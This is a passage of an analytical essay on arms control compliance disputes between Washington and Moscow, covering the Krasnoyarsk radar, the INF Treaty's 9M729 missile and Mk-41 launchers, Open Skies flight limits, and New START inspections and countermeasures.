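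In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to show the site to three members of Congress, along with scientists and journalists. They took more than 1,000 photographs. Podvig and Woolf report that the visitors found that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, and largely agreed that it was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. These findings undercut part of each government's argument. Soviet representatives later conceded in the Commission that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. In October Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction, but Secretary of State George Shultz told him that only dismantling the radar would be enough.

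### The counter-charge

The Soviet Union also accused the United States of violating the treaty, by putting a new radar into service at Thule in Greenland and building another at Fylingdales in England. Both were large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, and both were outside American territory. Washington replied that it had operated early-warning radars at both sites before 1972 and that the treaty let it modernise them. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, objected that none of the five radars at those sites in 1972 had been a phased array. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit.

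In November 1987, six senior Soviet officials signed a memo that proposed using the counter-charge to bargain. Under the plan, set out in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, the Soviet Union would extend its halt at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Fylingdales and agreed to talks about American radars. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the ABM Treaty.

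The trade never happened. In September 1988 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to turn Krasnoyarsk into an international space research centre. He also asked to send experts to Thule and promised to drop the Soviet complaint about the radar there if they found no violation. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Shultz's answer: "what you see is not as important as what we say." He meant that the treaty's exemption for existing sites decided the question, regardless of the equipment there. Still, the United States was refusing a visit to Thule after it had benefited from a visit to Krasnoyarsk.

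### Whether to declare a material breach

The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that by July 1988 Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to declare the radar a material breach of the treaty. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci thought that if Reagan would not act on such a clear violation, no later president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and back out, but has still committed a crime.

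Max Kampelman, an arms control negotiator, answered that everyone would take the words "material breach" as preparation for leaving a treaty that almost nobody in the room wanted to leave. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not think that one radar, still years from operating, met the definition of a material breach. Shultz, who was travelling, sent a message arguing that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to exploit missile defences in the near term, so releasing it from the treaty would be the greater danger. His message is attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, which also told Reagan that his officials had not found a proportionate response they could carry out. Reagan decided not to declare a breach before or during that year's review of the treaty.

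Washington instead refused to conclude START, a new treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. It also specified what it wanted removed. Nitze and Timbie listed two antennas and the two buildings that held them, and were willing to let the power supply and other support structures stay.

Gorbachev accepted without conditions in a letter to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an "open violation" of the treaty (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had two years earlier signed the memo proposing a trade. Dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

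### Why the outcomes differed

The most obvious difference is legal. Reagan could end American observance of SALT II with a speech. To suspend the ABM Treaty, he would have had to declare a material breach, and Paul Nitze, one of his arms control advisers, warned that the procedures that followed could tie the United States up for years. That gave the treaty's defenders time and arguments. But an agreement could last without legal force, as the Interim Agreement did when the two governments went on observing it for about nine years after it expired. Nor did legal force make the ABM Treaty permanent. The United States left in 2002 simply by giving six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause. It left because President George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited, not because of compliance. Reagan's science adviser had argued in 1988 that advancing Reagan's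 missile defence programme would eventually require leaving too.

The radar dispute was also easier to resolve because the radar was a single enormous building. Both sides agreed where it was and which way it faced, and anyone could see whether it was still standing. In the SS-25 dispute, the two governments disagreed about how much either missile could carry, and there was no visit that might have settled the question. The Soviet Union could demolish an unfinished radar, whereas giving up the SS-25 meant withdrawing a missile already in service. The visit to Krasnoyarsk made the Soviet denial harder to sustain, but Moscow took another two years to admit the violation.

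Gorbachev made the final decision, and some people credit him for the outcome. But he had already been in power for more than a year when Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits, and his government defended the radar until 1989. By then he wanted START, and American officials had told Soviet officials that the Senate was unlikely to approve it while the radar stood, so he had more to gain by admitting the violation than by denying it. In 1986 the United States had offered nothing comparable for correcting the SALT II violations.

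What the United States stood to lose militarily by leaving each treaty explains the different outcomes better than how much harm the violations did. Podvig and Woolf call the radar's military significance questionable, and the Soviet Union appears to have stayed within SALT II's main numerical ceilings. Leaving SALT II let the United States add bombers and keep its submarines, while leaving the ABM Treaty risked a race in missile defences that its own military leaders thought the Soviet Union would lead at first. The United States also had time to wait on the radar, because construction had stopped and the CIA estimated that repairing it would take three or four years, whereas the 131st bomber was due within months.

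## The INF Treaty: two accusations that were never jointly tested

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2019 because of a dispute over how far a Russian cruise missile could fly and what an American launcher in Romania could fire. A visitor could not easily see either of these, so the dispute was harder to settle than the one over Krasnoyarsk, where any visitor could see which way the radar faced. Washington and Moscow accused each other for five years, but their experts never examined the missile or the launcher together.

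### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach most of NATO's members in Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles in Western Europe while negotiating with the Soviet Union. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Both countries could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

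The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a report for the US Congress. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 in May 1991, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Unlike SALT II and the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty allowed on-site inspections. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, falling to ten, and could keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one missile plant in the other country. These rights lasted 13 years from the treaty's entry into force in June 1988, but the ban had no end date. Inspections stopped in May 2001, and from then on neither government had any right to check on the ground whether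 the other was building new missiles.

Extending the inspections might not have exposed a new missile. Inspectors could visit only sites the two governments had listed, and could not demand access to other places they found suspicious. Inspectors at factory gates watched for ballistic missiles, but the later dispute was about a cruise missile. Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in a December 2018 interview translated by MEMRI, a media monitoring group, that the inspections were aimed at destroying the weapons that existed in 1987.

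The treaty did leave a permanent forum, the Special Verification Commission, similar to the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. Either side could call a meeting to resolve a compliance question, and the other had to attend. But the Commission could not order an inspection or rule on who was right. By 2016 it had not met for sixteen years.

### How the United States built its case

The American charge concerned a cruise missile called the 9M729. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the reasoning in November 2018, in a statement published as ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. It had three steps:

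1. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such a test if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft and the launcher was used only for testing.
2. Russia flew the missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. This was also legal if the missile could go no further, because the treaty did not cover ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres.
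3. American analysts concluded that both tests involved the same missile. If so, Russia had a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher on land.

The short flights could not make the missile legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. The longest distance flown in a test was the measure for new ballistic missiles. A cruise missile that had never flown more than 480 kilometres could therefore still break the ban if its tank held enough fuel for 600.

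The United States took years to assemble its case. It noticed the tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible, told Congress in 2015 that for some time they might have been tests of a missile for ships or aircraft. Analysts learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Two senators suspected instead that the Obama administration had kept quiet until the Senate approved New START, a treaty on long-range weapons. No single test was a "smoking gun", and The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the two-part testing programme helped explain why the administration had not released one earlier.

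Russia denied the charge throughout, but its defence became more specific as the United States revealed more. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that a White House official, Christopher Ford, first named the missile publicly on 29 November 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed and said its range was legal. Ryabkov called it an upgrade of an existing missile in the Iskander system, with a more effective warhead, and said it had flown its maximum distance, about 480 kilometres, in September 2017. He objected to the American complaint that Russia had changed its story, saying Russia had none until Washington told it which missile was at issue.

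Two weeks after Ford's speech, Russia used a different argument in the Commission. *Saving the INF Treaty* (Mizin, 2018) reports that Russian officials defended the disputed tests under the exception for fixed launchers. That exception covers only missiles not meant for use on land, and Russia had already put the 9M729 on mobile launchers, so the argument works only if the long flights were of some other missile. Ryabkov suggested something similar when he said that Russia had tested many types of missile from various launchers at the same test range, Kapustin Yar. The dispute therefore depended on whether the long and short flights used the same missile, and American officials would not publish the evidence on that.

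### Accusing without showing the evidence

By 2017 the United States had privately given Russia the Russian name of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that built the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. It withheld the data it had used to calculate the missile's range. Coats believed that Russia kept asking for more to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. If Washington had shared its measurements of a flight, Russian engineers might have identified the sensor that made them and hidden the next test from it.

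Russia based its main defence on this secrecy. Ryabkov said that in five years the Americans had not produced "a single concrete piece of evidence", had refused to analyse the data jointly, and had supplied the dates of the suspect flights only five days before announcing they would leave the treaty. Mizin's account differs on the last point, saying that the United States disclosed the date and place of a launch at the December 2017 meeting.

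An innocent government would also have asked to see the evidence, so we can infer little about Russia's guilt from its request. Russia's willingness to explain its own tests is a better indication, since it could do so without the Americans revealing anything. Coats said Russia had refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. Ryabkov said Russian experts had corrected American mistakes about the timing of the tests and the launchers involved, but he gave no details in public.

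American allies received secret briefings that the public did not, but even they took years to commit themselves. The United States first briefed NATO in January 2014. In October 2018 NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, would still say only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". The alliance's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that December. An AI company that learned of a rival's lapse from an employee there would also have to choose how much to reveal, because the details that would convince outsiders might identify the employee.

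Stronger public evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 a senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). In the version of the story carried by Baird Maritime, a military source said that one launched on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the 480-kilometre maximum Russia had given. Ukraine has an interest in the accusation, and Russia could have improved the missile after 2019. But extending its range from 480 kilometres that far would have required a very large improvement, so the report makes the original charge considerably more likely to be true.

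### Russia's three counter-charges

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. The two governments had already argued about one of the complaints, over target missiles, by 2001, but Russia pressed its complaints harder after the United States accused it in 2014.

One Russian complaint was about the target rockets that the United States fires in missile defence tests. Some of these, such as the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Mizin accepts the Russian view that the treaty banned such missiles even as targets, but Article VII allowed booster rockets of this range for research. They had to serve only to test other objects, use no stages from the missile types the treaty had listed for destruction, and fly from fixed launchers at declared sites. The Minuteman II, a long-range missile, was not on that list. Russia also claimed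 that some targets contained guidance parts from the banned Pershing missiles, but the treaty let the owner remove those parts before destroying a missile. The charge therefore fails unless a particular launch broke one of the conditions.

The complaint about armed drones has more support in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that deliver weapons over the prohibited ranges. Some American armed drones match that description closely. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone is not really unmanned, since a pilot controls it from the ground, but that argument is strained. A better answer is that the treaty measured a cruise missile's range from its launch to its "point of impact", whereas a drone is supposed to return. The treaty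 also assumed that each missile had a separate launcher, whereas a drone takes off from a runway. The negotiators of 1987 were evidently thinking of weapons that fly one way, but they did not write that into the definition.

Russia cared most about the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty allowed Tomahawks at sea. But from May 2016 the United States also operated launchers derived from the Mk-41 on land, at an Aegis Ashore missile defence site in Romania, and it was planning another in Poland. Russia argued that a launcher able to fire Tomahawks was illegal on land.

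A launcher that might be able to fire a banned missile was illegal only if it, or another launcher of the same type, had held, launched or been tested with a ground-launched missile. Tomahawks fired from ships did not trigger this rule, and the treaty exempted the interceptors in Romania. The Congressional Research Service therefore thinks the launchers complied, but concedes that the definitions are somewhat circular, because a ground-launched missile is defined as one that comes from a ground launcher, and a ground launcher as one that launches such missiles.

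Russia's practical worry was more reasonable than its legal argument. American officials said the Romanian launchers shared only some structural parts with the naval version and lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment for Tomahawks, but Russia had no way to confirm this. Some earlier agreements had required weapons with different purposes to have visible differences tied to their capabilities, but the INF Treaty had no such rule. The United States was also slow to explain itself. The Arms Control Association noted in 2014 that the US government had not yet answered the charge in public.

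On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk-41 launcher on an island off California. The test showed that a Mk-41 on land could fire a missile the treaty had banned, so Russia had not invented the danger. It did not show that the launchers in Romania could do the same without new equipment. If the treaty had still been in force, the test would have been a violation and would have made every launcher of the same type illegal. The two governments would then have had to decide whether the Romanian launchers were the same type, and the treaty's definitions include no criteria for this.

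### From the public charge to the end of the treaty

The United States raised the missile with Russia privately in May 2013. In July 2014 it published its finding, without naming the missile, and President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose talks. Officials from both countries met that September. The Americans explained why they thought their own programmes were legal, the Russians denied everything, and neither side persuaded the other.

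The United States did not call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission until October 2016. The commission met on 15 and 16 November and made no progress. Russia deployed the missile the following month.

The Trump administration spent 2017 reviewing the treaty and then decided to try to save it. On 8 December it announced a plan that combined diplomacy, economic measures against the missile's makers, and research on an American equivalent. The treaty allowed research, and the administration promised to stop it if Russia complied. The Commission met again a few days later, and both governments agreed that the treaty still mattered. The State Department counted six meetings of technical experts from 2014 onwards, two of them in the Commission, and more than 30 other bilateral meetings at which Washington brought up the violation, according to VOA.

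Trump then changed course, announcing on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Reagan's advisers had warned that using the term "material breach" would look like preparation for leaving the ABM Treaty, but Trump had announced the INF withdrawal before Pompeo used it. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

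### Why nobody inspected anything

In March 2018, before Trump's announcement, Mizin suggested that a joint group of technical experts review all the charges. American inspectors might visit Kapustin Yar, Russians might inspect the launchers in Romania, and the two governments could write new definitions for drones and target missiles. He expected the Pentagon to object to letting Russians in.

Moscow was reluctant too. In his December 2018 interview, Ryabkov said Russia saw no reason to demonstrate the 9M729, because the treaty did not require it and the Americans would only demand to see more. He complained that they had already asked about every missile system Russia had tested at one site over a long period. He also said the United States had never asked to see the missile, only to have it destroyed.

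A month later, in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered, according to press reports, to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly 500 kilometres. In return, the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused. Andrea Thompson, who led their delegation, said that inspecting the missile would not establish its range, and that Russia had to destroy it.

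She had a point, because a long flight can prove that a missile has a long range, but a short flight proves little when the operator can put in less fuel. Inspectors who could measure the tank and engine might have made a useful estimate of the range. Russia offered no such access at its public display on 23 January, where foreign military attachés and journalists saw the missile's canister. Officers said the missile was slightly longer than an older model because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event public relations.

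Thompson's objection does not explain why the United States refused to open the site in Romania. Washington was confident that the launchers there were legal, and a visit might have removed Russia's most persuasive complaint. One visit could not have settled the matter permanently, because technicians could have added software later. A bigger obstacle may have been that trading visits would have treated a charge Washington thought false as equal to one it thought proven, and it might have been shown only a canister in return.

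Russia also made its offer late, three months after Trump announced the withdrawal, when it had little to lose by appearing open and the United States had little reason to reconsider. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* judged that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after the announcement.

### The moratorium that followed

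In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy missiles with the ranges the treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there, and invited the United States to make the same promise. NATO rejected the idea almost immediately because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729 and was breaking its own promise. The accusation was still unresolved after the treaty ended, and it hindered agreement on a replacement.

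In October 2020 Putin added inspections to the offer. Under the terms described in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025), the Americans could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and the Russians could visit the launchers in Romania and Poland. This was easier to verify than the Geneva proposal because inspectors would only have had to check whether the missile was there, not how far it could fly. But Russia could still have kept the missile elsewhere. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles and ways to inspect them, but it withdrew from the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

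Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Foreign Ministry's statement, quoted in TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*, blamed the arrival of American missile systems in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The Typhon, a ground launcher based on the Mk-41 that can fire Tomahawks, had gone to the Philippines in 2024 and taken part in exercises in Australia in July 2025. Besides the 9M729, Russia had developed a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik. It had used the Oreshnik against Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin said three days before the moratorium ended that mass production had begun.

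Each government can now point to real missiles on the other side. In September 2026, a Russian spokeswoman warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic stability (Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026)). In November, the Financial Times reported that Europe might resume talks with Russia about not deploying such missiles, according to Москва 24's *FT* (2026).

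### Pretext or poor procedure

Both governments had reasons to leave the treaty that were unrelated to the other's compliance, and Russia's came first. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave so it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia, with American support, proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined. In 2013 Putin called the Soviet decision to give up these weapons "questionable at best".

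Russia could have legally withdrawn from the treaty with six months' notice. Coats thought it stayed in so that the treaty would keep restraining the United States while Russia secretly built its missile. If so, Russia used its counter-charges to preserve a treaty it was violating rather than to justify leaving it.

The pretext explanation fits the United States better, at least from 2018. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he cited China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty and was building up missiles of the banned ranges, which no inspection in Russia could have changed. Before John Bolton became national security adviser and took the decision to Moscow, he had argued that Washington should treat the Russian breach as an opportunity to withdraw. According to Ryabkov, American officials told Moscow the decision was final, six weeks before Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to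 return to compliance.

But the charge was probably true, and the United States did not rush to use it. Obama kept the treaty for two and a half years after making the accusation public. Early in 2017 Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage and that the aim was to bring Russia back into compliance. NATO's European members supported the American finding on Russia. China's missiles could not have won their support, because the treaty protected them and they had little reason to give it up over a military problem in Asia.

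The rival view is that better procedures could have saved the treaty. Mizin thought a compromise was possible given the political will, partly because he doubted that Russia had broken the treaty deliberately. That doubt is hard to share given Coats's account of the testing programme. James Acton, quoted in *Statement on the INF Treaty and Recommendations for Managing the Fallout* (Vaddi and Perkovich, 2019), gave Russia most of the blame but thought the United States had committed "the smaller sin" of not exploring creative ways to save the treaty. Vaddi thought withdrawal was perhaps inevitable.

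By 2018 Vaddi was probably right. Procedures had a better chance between 2013 and 2016, when the American president wanted to keep the treaty and Russia had not yet deployed the missile. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that exposure was holding Russia back, because deployment would confirm the violation to the world. Yet the United States, which could have called the Commission at any time, waited until autumn 2016. Once the missile was in service, Russia would have had to scrap a working weapon to comply, and perhaps more than one. Mizin points out that if Russia had tested the 9M729 from an ordinary Iskander-M launcher, the treaty would have required it to destroy every launcher of that type.

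A right to inspect would have helped most with the problem of secret evidence. Both sides know what inspectors have seen, so an accuser can cite it without exposing a satellite or a spy. If American inspectors had had the right to visit Kapustin Yar at short notice in 2013 and measure the missile, Russia would have had to let them in or commit a violation that Washington could prove in public. A government that had designed its tests to look legal might well have refused, but NATO's members would not then have needed almost five years of secret briefings to decide whom to believe.

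## Open Skies and New START: retaliation in small steps

When the United States left the INF Treaty, it freed both countries from the ban. A government that would rather keep a treaty can respond to a violation with countermeasures instead. The United States took countermeasures against Russia under Open Skies from 2018 and under New START from 2023, but Russia did not return to full compliance with either treaty. Both countries had left Open Skies within four years. New START's limits on nuclear weapons lasted until the treaty expired, although by then neither government could fully verify the other's compliance.

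### Shorter flights over Kaliningrad and Hawaii

Members of the Open Skies Treaty may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory to observe military forces. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 34 members, and 1,500 flights from 2002, when the treaty took effect, to October 2019. The treaty's quotas let a country make no more flights than it accepts, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. A flight shared by several members counts only once against the observed country's quota. Both the observing and observed countries receive the images, and any other member can buy copies.

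Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and refused flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Georgia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* also lists a ban on flights over Chechnya and altitude limits over Moscow. The Georgian restriction grew out of a separate dispute over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. Russia recognises them as independent states, and the treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of the border of any non-member.

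Everyone knew which flights Russia had refused or shortened, so this dispute, unlike the one over the INF Treaty, did not involve secret evidence. The members disagreed about how much the violations mattered. Riddle, a website that publishes analysis of Russia, reports that European governments did not think they justified leaving and wanted to resolve them in the treaty's consultative commission. The 500-kilometre limit was only slightly too short to cover all of Kaliningrad, and from the right altitude a panoramic camera could see beyond the 10-kilometre strip. The Americans minded more, because members had to use two flights on Kaliningrad that they would otherwise have made over other parts of Russia. Other members had restricted flights too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Turkey had refused them near its border with Syria, and Georgia had refused to let Russia fly over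 its territory.

After objecting in the commission, the United States prepared its own restrictions on Russian flights for 1 January 2018. RFE/RL (2017) reported that they covered Alaska, where the United States bases missile interceptors, and Hawaii, home of its Pacific Fleet. Flights over Hawaii would be limited to 900 kilometres, about half the distance of a flight the previous October, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. An American official said the restrictions were meant to induce Russia to comply, and that Washington could reverse them if it did. The Moscow Times reported that Russia instead announced its own limits on American flights before the end of the year.

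The reciprocal limits did not restore compliance. When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, it gave the Russian restrictions as its main reason. Kaliningrad is full of troops and missiles, and Russia may have valued secrecy there more than longer flights over Hawaii. The limits may have delayed the American withdrawal. General Joseph Dunford, the top American military officer, had already told senators in 2017 that the treaty should not stay in place if Russia was not complying, and retaliating gave the government an alternative to leaving. But every round also reduced what the members could see of each other's territory, and the treaty's whole purpose was to let them see it.

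Davis records in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the American exit took effect on 22 November 2020. It affected Russia much more than the limits over Hawaii had. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the images to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share the images, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

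### What New START limited and how inspectors checked it

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to bring their long-range nuclear forces under three ceilings. The table compares these ceilings with the last figures Russia declared before the data exchanges stopped and the figures the United States published soon afterwards. The figures come from *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

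| What the treaty counted | Ceiling | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 |
| Warheads on them (each bomber counts as one) | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Twice a year, each government gave the other a database of its forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges, it notified the other whenever a weapon moved or changed status, such as when a missile went into storage. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. The two sides could also exchange telemetry from up to five missile launches a year.

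Each country could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), when inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked it themselves. They could do this with up to ten missiles a year.

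If one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, inspectors checking ten missiles a year at random would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 96 percent chance within three. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

The treaty also set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Like the ABM Treaty's commission, it could discuss disputes but not rule on them.

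### The converted launchers

New START's longest dispute was over whether the United States could exclude some of its launchers and bombers from the treaty's limits. When the limits came fully into force in February 2018, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. It had reached that figure partly by converting 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could not deliver nuclear weapons. Russia replied that it could not confirm this, according to the Arms Control Association. It also complained that the United States had excluded four silos by calling them "training silos". If these 101 launchers and bombers had counted, the American total would have been 901.

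The submarine launchers were the hardest part. The Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. A shipyard could undo this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* points out that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and Washington argued that Russian inspectors could always check that the tubes remained disabled. But the treaty also required that the other side be able to confirm the results. If a procedure was ambiguous, the country using it had to demonstrate it, and the text did not say what should happen if the other side remained unconvinced.

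Russia's complaint was therefore reasonable, but it had weak grounds for calling the conversions cheating. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the United States chose its method in good faith, but that it would probably have raised a similar complaint if Russia had used the same method.

The commission kept this dispute from damaging the treaty for several years. In 2018 a Russian official said Moscow would discuss an extension only once the United States returned to full compliance. Yet in 2021, with the dispute still open, Russia agreed to extend the treaty by five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), the two sides also reached an understanding on extra voluntary measures for the submarines. But Russian inspectors could use these measures only during a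 visit, and the main American argument also depended on such visits.

### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the two governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, after each had made two that year. The commission did not meet in 2020, and its last session was in October 2021.

In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause. When it gave notice of an inspection that August, Russia exempted all its sites, citing a treaty clause on temporary exemptions. The United States answered that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. Russia said it had exempted the sites because Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States. The State Department replied that the inspectors already had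 visas, their aircraft had usable routes, and they could also take commercial flights. Russia could have tested these assurances by announcing an inspection, but it had not announced one since February 2020.

The commission might have resolved this at a session planned for November 2022 in Egypt, but Russia called it off four days beforehand. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, reports that the order came from the highest political level.

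On 31 January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections and for failing to reschedule the commission's session within the required 45 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* notes that the United States did not accuse Russia of having too many weapons and thought it was probably within the warhead limit. To return to compliance, Russia only had to admit inspectors and attend a meeting.

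Russia refused to do either. The Russian Foreign Ministry wrote in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) that any concession would be "unjustified, untimely and inappropriate" until the United States changed its hostile policy. It objected above all to American support for Ukraine, and said Ukraine had tried to attack some of the bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty.

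The Russian Foreign Ministry justified the suspension by declaring the United States in material breach, citing the converted launchers and bombers among other complaints. The conversion charge was five years old, and Russia had extended the treaty despite it. If the conversions had been the real problem, Russia would have had the most to gain from resuming inspections. Instead it said it would reverse the suspension if Washington worked towards "general de-escalation". The charge therefore looks like a pretext for the suspension, although Russia was probably sincere when it first raised the issue. Heather Williams, an analyst whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia was probably trying to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine.

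Putin stressed that he was suspending New START, not leaving it, and Russia promised to keep within the treaty's numerical limits until it expired. Russia stopped sending data and treaty notifications on 28 February.

### Four countermeasures

The United States considered Russia's suspension of New START invalid and Russia still bound by the treaty. It could have suspended the whole treaty in return, but that would have released both countries from the limits. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists what the United States withheld instead.

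| Obligation | What Russia had done | American response | What the United States kept doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly data | Did not provide the update due on 30 March 2023 | Withheld its own update from that date | Published its overall totals in May |
| Notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 | Announced missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements of 1988 and 1989 |
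| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | From 1 June 2023, revoked inspectors' visas, denied new ones and withdrew clearance for their aircraft | Offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied |
| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Said in June 2023 that it would provide none | Nothing, since the treaty required only an agreed exchange |

These measures followed the legal rules closely. Washington warned Russia in advance, matched each step to something Russia had already stopped doing, and said how Russia could end them. With that much notice, Russia could hardly mistake them for new violations. Officials from both countries talked in the week before the June measures took effect. An American official said afterwards that Moscow "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

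The American countermeasures had little chance of changing Russia's mind because they withheld things it had already given up. Russia had not sent an inspector for more than three years, and it had stopped supplying data knowing that it might receive none. Withholding telemetry took nothing more from Russia, since the exchange required a meeting that Russia refused to attend. A proportionate response usually resembles the violation, so a party willing to lose the benefit of a rule can ignore the threat of losing it. Russia wanted a change in American policy on Ukraine, which Washington would not trade for inspections.

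The visa measure also weakened the American response to a Russian complaint. Russia had claimed since August 2022 that its inspectors could not travel to the United States, and the United States could call this false until it revoked the visas.

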